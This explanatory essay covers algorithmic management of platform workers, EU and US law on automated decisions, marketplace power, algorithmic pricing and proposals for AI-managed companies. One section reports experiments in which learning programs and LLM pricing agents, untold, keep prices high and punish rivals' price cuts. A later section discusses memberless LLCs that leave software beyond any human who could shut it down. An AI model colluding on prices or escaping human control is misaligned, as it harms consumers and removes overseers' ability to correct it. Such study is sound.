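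Pay is even harder to attribute to algorithms. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. Most French delivery platforms treat their couriers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not protect them, and this may affect their pay more than how an algorithm sets the fee for each trip. Online platforms also bring in people whom other employers overlook. Among the workers in Eurofound's sample who had no other paid work, 32% were homemakers, 20% were students and 16% were unemployed. Some of them may prefer strictly managed platform work to having no job.

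### The Platform Work Directive and other limits in law

The European Union's most specific rules cover people who work through apps. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, starts with employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, courts must presume the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of their workers as independent contractors, who get no minimum wage or sick pay.

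A separate chapter covers algorithmic management, and most of it protects the self-employed as well. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the worker is off work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union. They must tell workers the main factors their automated systems use and how much each factor counts. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

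To prevent nominal oversight, the directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to override it, and it bars the platform from punishing them for doing so. Data protection authorities can fine a platform that breaks these rules as much as they could under the EU's general privacy law, up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for large companies.

The directive depends on national governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already adopted parts of the rules. Germany was further behind. Its upper house asked the government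 for a bill in late September, but the ministry had published no draft, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act quickly, The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's court can fine countries that delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law as they adopt the directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

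The directive also leaves out most of the workers in this history. It covers companies that organise work at a customer's request through a website or app, so it would not apply to the garden centre's rota or a retailer's own warehouse. The OECD notes a debate in Europe about wider rules on algorithmic management, including limits on the data employers may collect.

Courts had begun to set limits before the directive existed. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for allocating shifts, which gave riders worse access to later shifts if they missed one they had booked, even if they were ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli use the case to show how software can penalize collective action without anyone having ordered it to. A human supervisor who cut strikers' hours would know what he was doing and might leave messages that could serve as evidence, whereas the Deliveroo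 riders had to show how the rule affected them. In the same year Spain's Supreme Court ruled that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the company.

The United States has a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. Oregon's 2017 scheduling law makes large retail, hospitality and food companies pay workers half their wages for hours cancelled at short notice. The garden centre's employee would get $30 for the cancelled shift if the company were big enough for the law to apply. California passed a law in 2021 that requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that stop them taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2025 its legislature voted to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom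 vetoed that bill in October, saying its restrictions were too broad and would also catch harmless tools.

### Whether human review changes the outcome

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending and closing drivers' accounts without human involvement. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passengers' ratings between 2018 and 2022. It suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud or when ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, whose regulator worked with the Dutch on the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention"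 in these decisions. EU privacy law generally forbids fully automated decisions that affect people so seriously.

Uber is appealing the fine. The company called it disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That may well be true of its current policies, since the regulator accepts that Uber has stopped the practice. The appeal could succeed. By one count in May 2026, courts had annulled or were still hearing challenges to close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines under this law.

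Some evidence suggests that review can change many decisions. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an app had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The workers who were cleared had already lost access to the app, and a driver with a car loan might not be able to wait for the outcome.

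Reviewing a decision before it takes effect avoids this problem. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the result affects anyone. The Platform Work Directive likewise requires a human to make the initial decision on suspensions.

But someone who clicks "approve" on every suspension would satisfy a careless reading of that rule. PPC Land reports that the Dutch regulator said in draft guidance from 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and use that authority when a case calls for it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the EU's general laws on privacy and AI deal poorly with the quality of oversight. The directive is better on this point, but no law can easily ensure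 that reviewers have enough time. The interviews in the Philippines took twice as long to review when an AI had conducted them, and a company that adopts software to save labour has an obvious reason to employ few reviewers and give each a heavy workload.

The same experiment shows a subtler limit, which is that a person can decide freely and conscientiously but still depend on what the software finds out and passes on. Human recruiters made every hiring decision and could reject anyone, yet applicants' chances of an offer rose by 12% because an AI had asked the questions. The influence seems to have been benign in this case, but if the AI had asked worse questions, the recruiters would have had no simple way to notice, because they would never have heard the answers to better ones.

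European limits on automated decisions may also loosen. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the privacy rule behind the Uber fine. The proposal would let a company make a decision entirely by automated means, even where a human could have made it, if the company met certain conditions. The Platform Work Directive separately requires a human decision, so platform workers might keep a protection that the proposal would weaken for bank customers and ordinary employees.

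Even an excellent reviewer looks at only one case at a time. A reviewer at the garden centre could restore a cancelled shift for a worker with a good reason, but the ratio of 30 customers per worker would not change. A reviewer at a ride-hailing company could forgive one driver's low rating without changing the threshold that triggered the suspension. Whoever sets the ratio and the threshold has far more power over the staff as a whole, and in all these firms that is still a person, usually a senior manager whom the workers have never met. The directive covers some of these choices. It requires platforms to disclose the main factors, consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes, and alter or drop a system that violates workers' rights. A company that let an AI choose the ratio as well would remove the last regular human decision from the process, and workers' right to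 have their own cases reviewed would not restore it.

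## Online platforms make and enforce the rules of markets, 2000s to 2026

Large online marketplaces and app stores set quotas and thresholds for many thousands of other businesses, much as an employer's software does for the company's own staff. Some of these businesses compete with the platform's own products. They own their stock and can close whenever they like, but the platform company decides which of them may sell, which ones customers see first, what share of each sale it keeps, who wins disputes between buyers and sellers, and which sellers have to leave. Software has applied most of these rules since eBay and Amazon grew large in the 2000s.

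### From admission to expulsion

A new seller on Amazon uploads identity documents and bank details, and needs extra approval to sell certain kinds of goods. App stores are stricter. Apple reviews every app before release, using both people and automated checks, and in most countries a developer it rejects has no other practical way to get an app onto an iPhone.

Once admitted, sellers depend on ranking, because few shoppers look past the first screen of results. The platform's software ranks offers by a score based on things such as price, delivery time and past sales. A seller can also pay for an advertisement near the top of the results. If several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the software assigns the main purchase button to one of them, and most buyers never look at the others. Amazon typically keeps about 15% of a sale, and Apple keeps 15% or 30% of a digital purchase.

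Platforms also settle disputes. By the early 2010s, eBay was handling about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, most of them without any employee taking part.

A change in ranking can hurt a business as badly as a fine. Suppose a lamp maker sells 100 lamps a month, 80 through one marketplace and 20 through her own website. The marketplace starts giving more weight in its rankings to next-day delivery, which she cannot offer, and her sales there fall by half. Her total sales drop by 40%, to 60 lamps, and her website would have to triple its sales to make up the loss. Nobody has accused her of anything, so she gets no hearing. The change may still be good for shoppers, who get their lamps sooner, and for the sellers who took her place.

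### A suspension from trigger to appeal

When a platform suspends a seller, it at least gives a reason. Amazon tells sellers to keep defective orders below 1% of their total, counting any order that leads to a bad rating, a refund claim or a disputed card payment. Suppose two sisters sell bicycle lights on Amazon and ship 800 orders in sixty days. Seven defective orders put their rate at 0.9%. If weak batteries lead to complaints about two more orders, the rate rises to 1.1% and Amazon's software deactivates their account.

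Their listings disappear at once. Unsold lights may still be in Amazon's warehouse, and Amazon can hold back money it owes them while it investigates the account. To appeal, the sisters have to submit a plan that explains what caused the problem, what they have done about it and how they will keep it from happening again. They don't know whether a person or a program will read the plan, and a vague one is likely to get a standard refusal. If the appeal takes two weeks, they lose nearly 190 orders at their usual rate of sales, even if they win.

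Sellers who seek help outside the platform get it slowly. In the United States, Amazon's contract generally sends disputes with sellers to private arbitration. Until 2019 the company reserved the right to block accounts immediately without giving reasons, but it changed its terms that year under pressure from the German competition authority. An EU regulation that took effect in 2020 requires platforms to give reasons for a suspension, run a complaints system and disclose the main factors behind their rankings. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, arguing that newer laws contain many of the same protections.

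The 1% rule is easy to defend, because the batteries were weak and a marketplace that tolerated such sellers would soon lose its customers. The sisters would object instead that one company wrote the rule, judged the case, enforced the penalty and heard the appeal.

### Functional sovereignty

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale called this kind of power "functional sovereignty" in 2017. In *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, written about Amazon for the LPE Project, he argued that the largest digital firms had gone from taking part in markets to controlling the terms on which others can sell. A state rules everything that happens in its territory, whereas a firm with functional sovereignty would rule a single activity, such as letting rooms or selling goods, wherever people do it. Pasquale expected such firms to want more of the government's work. For example, Airbnb might use its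 data to regulate housing in place of city officials, and star ratings on LinkedIn might replace occupational licences.

Pasquale explained Amazon's position partly by network effects. Shoppers go where most sellers are and sellers go where most shoppers are, which makes it hard for a new marketplace to attract either. Shoppers also have a reason to prefer Amazon in case of a dispute, because a customer with hundreds of past orders can threaten to take a good deal of business away, and has no such influence over a small shop she has used once. Pasquale also blamed the state. As class actions became harder to bring and arbitration clauses spread, courts became less useful to consumers, who sensibly turned to the platform instead. He cited Rory Van Loo's description of the "corporation as courthouse", which can be more efficient than a small claims court but may decide cases by standards outsiders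 cannot see.

His evidence about cities is weaker. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters, Chicago offered to let it keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes, and Stonecrest, Georgia, offered to create a town with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as mayor. But a carmaker choosing a factory site can set off a similar contest without having any power to govern. Neither Chicago nor Stonecrest won, and in 2019 Amazon abandoned its plans for New York after local opposition.

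One reply to Pasquale is that platforms compete, though this protects traders only if a rival platform's rules are better. The lamp maker could move to Etsy or Walmart's website, and a survey cited by a US House subcommittee in 2020 found that 37% of Amazon's sellers had no other source of income, so most did. Large platforms can also lose market share. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a monopoly in social networking, finding that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. Apple and Google, however, ran competing app stores for more than a decade with the same standard commission of 30%.

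Traders also agree to the terms, and many of them do well. This is a good answer to a complaint about a fee stated in the contract, but a poor one to the lamp maker, who agreed to a ranking formula that she could not read and that the company could change the following week. Hale would have added that people also sign contracts when they have nowhere else to go.

### What governments have made platforms change

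The most serious objection to calling platforms sovereign is that states can overrule them. The EU does this mainly through the Digital Markets Act, which applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need to reach customers. The Act bans certain practices in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove each time that a practice damaged a market. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own services above similar services from others.

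On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking that ban and €430 million for restricting app developers who wanted to direct customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The ranking case covers nine services, from flights and hotels to translation and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, describes how someone who searches for "play solitaire" gets a playable game on the results page. Google wrote the game itself rather than finding it by searching websites, so the Commission treated it as a separate service that competes with other firms' games.

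Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, replied that the law forces the company to remove features that Europeans like, such as live hotel prices. Fortune (2026) quotes him blaming "a small group of self-serving complainants". Hotel prices on the results page do save travellers a click, even if booking websites lose customers as a result.

The case also took a long time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) records that Google had to comply from 7 March 2024, that the investigation opened later that month and that preliminary findings followed a year later. Google maintained in its 2025 compliance report that it already obeyed the law, and made no further changes. The ranking fine was 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or about eleven hours of revenue. The order to stop matters more than the fine. PPC Land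 (2026) reports that Google had sixty days to comply before facing further penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The decision does not cover Google's AI-written summaries, which appear on the same results pages.

Other companies have also resisted the Act without success. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, and in July 2026 Apple lost a case against the Act's application to the iPhone's operating system and App Store, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). But *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists possible breaches by six gatekeepers, including Amazon, and concludes that they probably still break the law "far too often". Governments can also hinder one another. The Commission fined Google while Washington was preparing new tariffs, according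 to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

The United States relies mainly on lawsuits, which have produced narrower remedies than the government wanted. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he banned Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Both sides appealed. In April 2025 another judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the technology for online advertising, and the government asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange.

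App developers have won more direct relief. A jury decided in 2023 that Google's Play store was an illegal monopoly, and an injunction that took effect in October 2025 let American developers point users to other ways of paying. A court had ordered Apple to allow something similar in 2021. Apple complied but charged a 27% commission on purchases made outside its store, so developers saved almost nothing after paying a card processor. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on those purchases, though an appeals court later allowed Apple to seek a smaller one.

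Governments can overrule these companies, so "sovereignty" is too strong a word for their power. Pasquale's description fits better from the trader's point of view. The lamp maker cannot wait twenty-eight months for a ruling on someone else's ranking, so for her the platform's decision is in practice final.

The case closest to hers is the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Amazon, filed in 2023 and set for trial in February 2027. The commission alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. It also alleges that a secret program, Project Nessie, raised Amazon's prices where it predicted other shops would follow, earning the company more than $1 billion. Amazon says the commission misdescribes the program and that the company stopped using it years ago.

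### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Companies smaller than Amazon can also use pricing software. More than a third of the sellers in a 2015 sample of Amazon's best-selling items had automated their prices. Two shopkeepers who agree to keep prices up break competition law. Watching each other and avoiding a price war without any agreement is called tacit collusion by economists, and it is usually legal.

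*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn tacit collusion by themselves. Its basic simulation has two firms with similar products. In each period, each firm's program chooses one of fifteen prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. When both firms charge the competitive price, neither could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. The programs start with no knowledge of the market, cannot communicate and are not told to collude.

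They use Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period, and fifteen columns, one for each price it could charge now. Every cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program corrects the cell it has just used:

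new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on profit one period later. If the old estimate for a price is 5, α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the profit is 0.3 and the highest estimate in the next row is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 4.94), or about 5.04. The programs pick prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

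Once the programs settled, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, depending on how they learned and experimented. At 85%, firms that would each earn $100 under competition and $200 in a cartel would earn $185. In one set of runs, the share was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had settled at 1.78, the other cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods, and the program that had made the first cut lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit on average. The programs had learned to punish price cuts temporarily. Programs without a memory, which could not respond to earlier price cuts, priced close to the competitive level.

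The main weakness is that the programs settle slowly. At middling settings they needed 850,000 periods on average, which is more than 2,300 years of daily price changes, or about nineteen months at one change a minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, though, and there is some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The economists had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns because the stations did not disclose it.

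Language models need only written instructions, which removes most of the delay caused by Q-learning's long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the first experiments on whether AI would still collude without that training, run by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer. They found that language models did collude, and that harmless-looking changes in the instructions affected how high prices went.

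In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up pricing close to cost in such a market. Language models that received the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that received a summary of their own profits and chose a mixture of prices for 25 periods at a time moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to price just below it, and both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps prices up.

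Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than these simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that experiments usually use near-identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. In Calvano and colleagues' study, however, the programs still earned 71% of the extra profit a cartel would make, even when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. AI that shops for consumers may create another problem. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers each learn to exploit the biases of these shopping agents, again without any agreement.

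### How the RealPage case ended

The largest legal fight over pricing software concerned RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the software collected confidential data on leases, renewals and empty flats from competing landlords and used it to advise all of them. Rules called guardrails overrode the ordinary calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. It alleged that RealPage and its customers knew the software would align landlords' prices.

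RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. Data used to train its models must be at least twelve months old and cannot come from active leases. Limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation. A monitor will check compliance for three years. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case against it was still active.

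Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about fifty landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court never decided who was right. Other landlords have settled with federal or local authorities, so the case changed business practice but gave later courts little precedent.

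The federal settlement also addresses only one way of keeping prices high, the use of confidential data. Calvano and colleagues' programs used only each other's past prices, which anyone can look up in many online markets. A landlord's software that learned from advertised rents in the same way could comply with every restriction on confidential data and still avoid price wars.

### The firm's rules and the software's

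Calvano and Calzolari explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* that in older pricing systems, such as those airlines and hotels use, the programmer stays in charge of strategy. People also still decide most platform rules. People at Amazon set the 1% limit on defective orders, and people at Apple set a 30% commission. Software lets the companies apply these rules to far more traders than any staff could supervise.

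The division is less clear with ranking. Managers choose an aim, such as more purchases per search, and the software learns from millions of searches which features of an offer advance that aim. This process could have produced the extra weight on next-day delivery that cost the lamp maker 40% of her sales, without anyone proposing it. The company could reverse the change if someone there noticed it and had a reason to do so.

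Of the rules discussed here, learned prices come closest to being set by the software itself. Calvano and colleagues' programs were not instructed to charge 1.78 or to punish price cuts. But people had given them a memory and set them to count future profit, and without either, most of the extra profit disappeared. Bichler and colleagues likewise changed the outcome by changing what information the agent received and how often it acted. A firm that makes these choices may not foresee a high price, but it can reasonably be held responsible for one, and regulators can order it to choose differently.

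This works less well when several firms each install a program that looks sensible on its own, but together the programs produce a high price. Any firm could switch its program off, but if the others' programs punish price cuts, the first firm to lower its price would lose money. All of them might then go on charging a price that none of their managers chose.

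## The law begins to allow companies managed by software, 2013 to 2026

Landlords' pricing software belongs to companies with human directors, whom shareholders can sue and courts can question. Company law usually assumes that a company has such directors. But since about 2013, some legal scholars have argued that certain American companies can lawfully operate without them, and in 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted laws for companies managed by AI. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

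### What human directors answer for

Delaware's rule that directors must be human is common. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Germany allows only humans on the management boards of its stock corporations. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm had joined its board, but the algorithm had no legal status as a director. The human directors had agreed not to invest without its approval.

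Courts can make directors pay damages for their failures, though they rarely do. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute presentation. The next year Delaware changed its law to let shareholders excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A board that approved an AI's merger proposal just as quickly might therefore not have to pay damages.

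Shareholders cannot excuse directors' disloyalty or bad faith, and bad faith includes making no attempt to monitor the company. In 2019 the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who handed a company to an AI and never looked at the results would probably break their duty to monitor it, though reading a monthly safety report, even one written by an AI, would probably be enough to meet it.

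A limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company, can have even less human management. It needs no board, and its owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. Delaware lets that agreement abolish managers' duties of loyalty and care, as long as a basic contractual duty of good faith remains.

### The company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, used this freedom to devise a company with no people in it. He began writing about the idea around 2013, when Bitcoin had made it possible for a program to hold money without a bank account. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, he argues that software can gain the main powers of a legal person, or something very close to them, by controlling an LLC.

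Suppose Nora owns a program that licenses photographs to magazines. She files a short form and pays a fee to form an LLC with herself as the only member. She then adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the program decides, and transfers the photographs, the program and some money to the company. Finally, she withdraws as a member and lets nobody take her place.

Some companies are already bound by what software calculates. Bayern points out that some businesses pay their owners by complex formulas that software computes and no human follows in detail, and that the results are enforceable if the operating agreement makes them so. Nora's withdrawal is more unusual. As long as she is a member, she can rewrite the agreement and overrule the program. Once she leaves, nobody has that right, but the company can still own property, sign contracts and sue. It is then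 a memberless LLC, which Bayern calls a "zero-member LLC".

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. The act lists the provisions that an agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Before leaving, Nora could therefore write into the agreement that the company will continue indefinitely without members.

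Bayern's reading of New York's law is less convincing. The law gives a company without members 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", and he takes this as explicit permission for such companies to exist. But the full provision gives this time to the last member's legal representative, who can save the company by agreeing to continue it and bringing in a new member. The drafters were probably thinking of an heir who needs a few months to settle an estate. A court could easily decide that an agreement may extend the deadline but cannot remove the need for a successor.

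Other lawyers tell Bayern that courts would reject the result as absurd, or as something no legislature intended. He replies that legislatures have been growing more permissive. Vermont lets an LLC run all of its governance through blockchain technology, a form of shared digital record-keeping. He also doubts that anyone would be in a position to complain. If Nora's company bought a house, the seller would not need to see the operating agreement, and it would be odd to let the seller reclaim the house merely because the buyer turned out to be software. Under the uniform act, only a member can ask a court to dissolve a company because its business is unlawful, and Nora's company has no members. The state could still dissolve it for failing to pay fees or file reports, and prosecutors could go after its assets.

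Bayern replies that it is hard to say where an autonomous company begins. Single-member LLCs are widely accepted, and he sees little practical difference between an LLC with no members and one whose only member always follows the software and has promised by contract not to change the operating agreement. He makes the same point about an LLC with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. This is a fair account of nominal oversight, but even a nominal member can matter in an emergency. A judge could order her to shut the program down, or she could break her promise and pay damages. With a memberless LLC, the judge would have to address the order to the company, and the software would control whether the company obeyed.

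No court seems to have ruled on Bayern's method. If one state accepted it, the effects could spread to other states, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal organisation.

### A warning in 2018 and a proposal in 2026

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed that the method worked and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies without human controllers would at first do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, where their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest. A legal identity would also help conceal that software was in control. A landlord who rented a warehouse to Brightwater Services LLC would have no reason to suspect that no person controlled the company.

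LoPucki doubted that governments could stop algorithms from controlling companies. He argued that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that a company whose home state banned the practice could quickly move to another. States also compete for the fees that companies pay, so some would have a reason to welcome it. American governments also did not know who controlled the companies they had chartered, and that is still largely true. In 2024 a federal law began to require most small companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

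The crime wave has not visibly arrived. This is only mildly reassuring, because until recently no software could have run such a company for long. Criminals can also hide behind ordinary shell companies, which are easier to set up and let them keep control of the money.

*How to Count AIs* expects the aims of AI-managed companies to drift towards those of their managers, but it still proposes creating such companies. Its Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, would be owned by humans and managed by AI, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The aim is to make AIs easier to identify, which is difficult because an AI agent has no body, can copy itself, and may consist of several models working together. If such a group sent a school the wrong chemical for its swimming pool, the school would first need to know which human the AIs were acting for. It would also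 help to know which AI to correct. An A-corp would have a known human owner, and because its money and computing power would be limited, the AIs running it would have a reason to keep out copies with other aims.

LoPucki feared that legal identity would conceal AI, whereas the A-corp proposal relies on legal identity to reveal it. Both could be right about different companies. A register would help the school a good deal if it showed which companies AI runs and who owns them, but one that listed only a name and a postal address would help Brightwater Services.

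### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a company form much like the A-corp, called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. A state committee on AI proposed it, and Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, reports that legislators will not consider it until 2027.

An AIC would have exactly one owner and an AI agent as its manager, which would run the business and record every action it took. The company could have any lawful purpose except banking. But the owner would keep a lot of control, since it could read all the company's records, change the agent's abilities and training, and dissolve the company at any time. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have 30 days to appoint another and would have to run the business in the meantime. Only the owner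 could sue to enforce the company's rights.

The owner would also have to put in enough cash to keep the company "adequately capitalized". The company's assets would have to exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by Delaware's Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. Suppose the minimum is $50,000. An AIC that advises factories on maintenance has assets of $120,000, including $60,000 in cash, and owes $60,000. It passes both tests, because its debts plus the minimum come to $110,000 and it holds more than $50,000 in cash. Its agent then gives bad advice that causes $400,000 of damage at a factory. The company now has $120,000 to meet debts of $460,000, or about 26 cents for each dollar it owes.

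The draft is unclear about who would bear the rest of the loss. One clause protects the owner from liability for the company's acts if the company had adequate capital at the time, as it did here. Another requires the owner to add whatever money the company needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second clause would make the owner pay in just over $390,000, enough to cover the whole loss, and would leave the owner little protection. The drafters probably did not intend this. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who did most of the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the scheme for its liability shield.

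Two presumptions deal with the difficulty of proving what an AI knew or intended. A court would presume that the agent and the company knew any fact the agent held or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the maintenance agent had a file showing that a valve was cracked, the company could not easily argue that software knows nothing. The first presumption could be harsh, because a model trained on millions of engineering papers could derive facts no human manager would have known.

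These presumptions do not extend to the owner. The owner would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, including violations it should have recognised. It would also be liable if it let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve a company that broke the law, lacked capital or went beyond its purpose. This is a clear improvement on the uniform act, under which only a member could ask.

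All of this would begin as a trial. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would admit companies one by one. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the scheme would close after 30 months. Applicants could ask for exemptions from state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse, and criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply. An AIC would have to tell its business partners that it was part of a test and when the test would end. It could test its service only with other organisations, so it might sell T-shirts to shops but not directly to consumers. An official could suspend a test and order the company dissolved without first going to court.

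Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban on autonomous companies would fail and drive them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They say a company with its own capital would at least give injured people someone to sue. Both have an interest in the scheme's success, because Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay founded Norm Ai, the firm leading the state's partnership with industry on it. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of the state's revenues, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. This is the competition for fees that LoPucki warned about, although the Delaware trial has far more safeguards than he expected such competition to produce.

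### Whether a memberless LLC could own one

The draft requires every AIC to have an owner, and an AIC that loses its owner must dissolve, but the owner need not be human. In the trial, a human could not own an AIC directly, because only organisations formed under Delaware law may apply. An LLC qualifies, and the draft does not require the LLC to have members of its own, so Bayern's method may still be possible.

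Suppose Nora forms a Delaware LLC, binds it to follow her program and has it apply to own an AIC. After the committee approves, she withdraws from the LLC. An AIC must file a new document when it changes owners, but the same LLC still owns this one. If the LLC can survive without her, software now controls both the company and its owner. The rule that makes owners pay for fraud would then reach only the LLC's money.

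The LLC probably could not survive. Delaware's LLC law, which resembles New York's, dissolves a company without members unless a successor joins within 90 days or another period set in the agreement. If a court refused to accept a thousand years as that period, the LLC would dissolve, and the AIC would lose its owner and have to dissolve too. Nora might avoid this by leaving behind two LLCs that own each other, because each would then have a member. The draft forbids an AIC to own another AIC but doesn't forbid ordinary LLCs to own each other.

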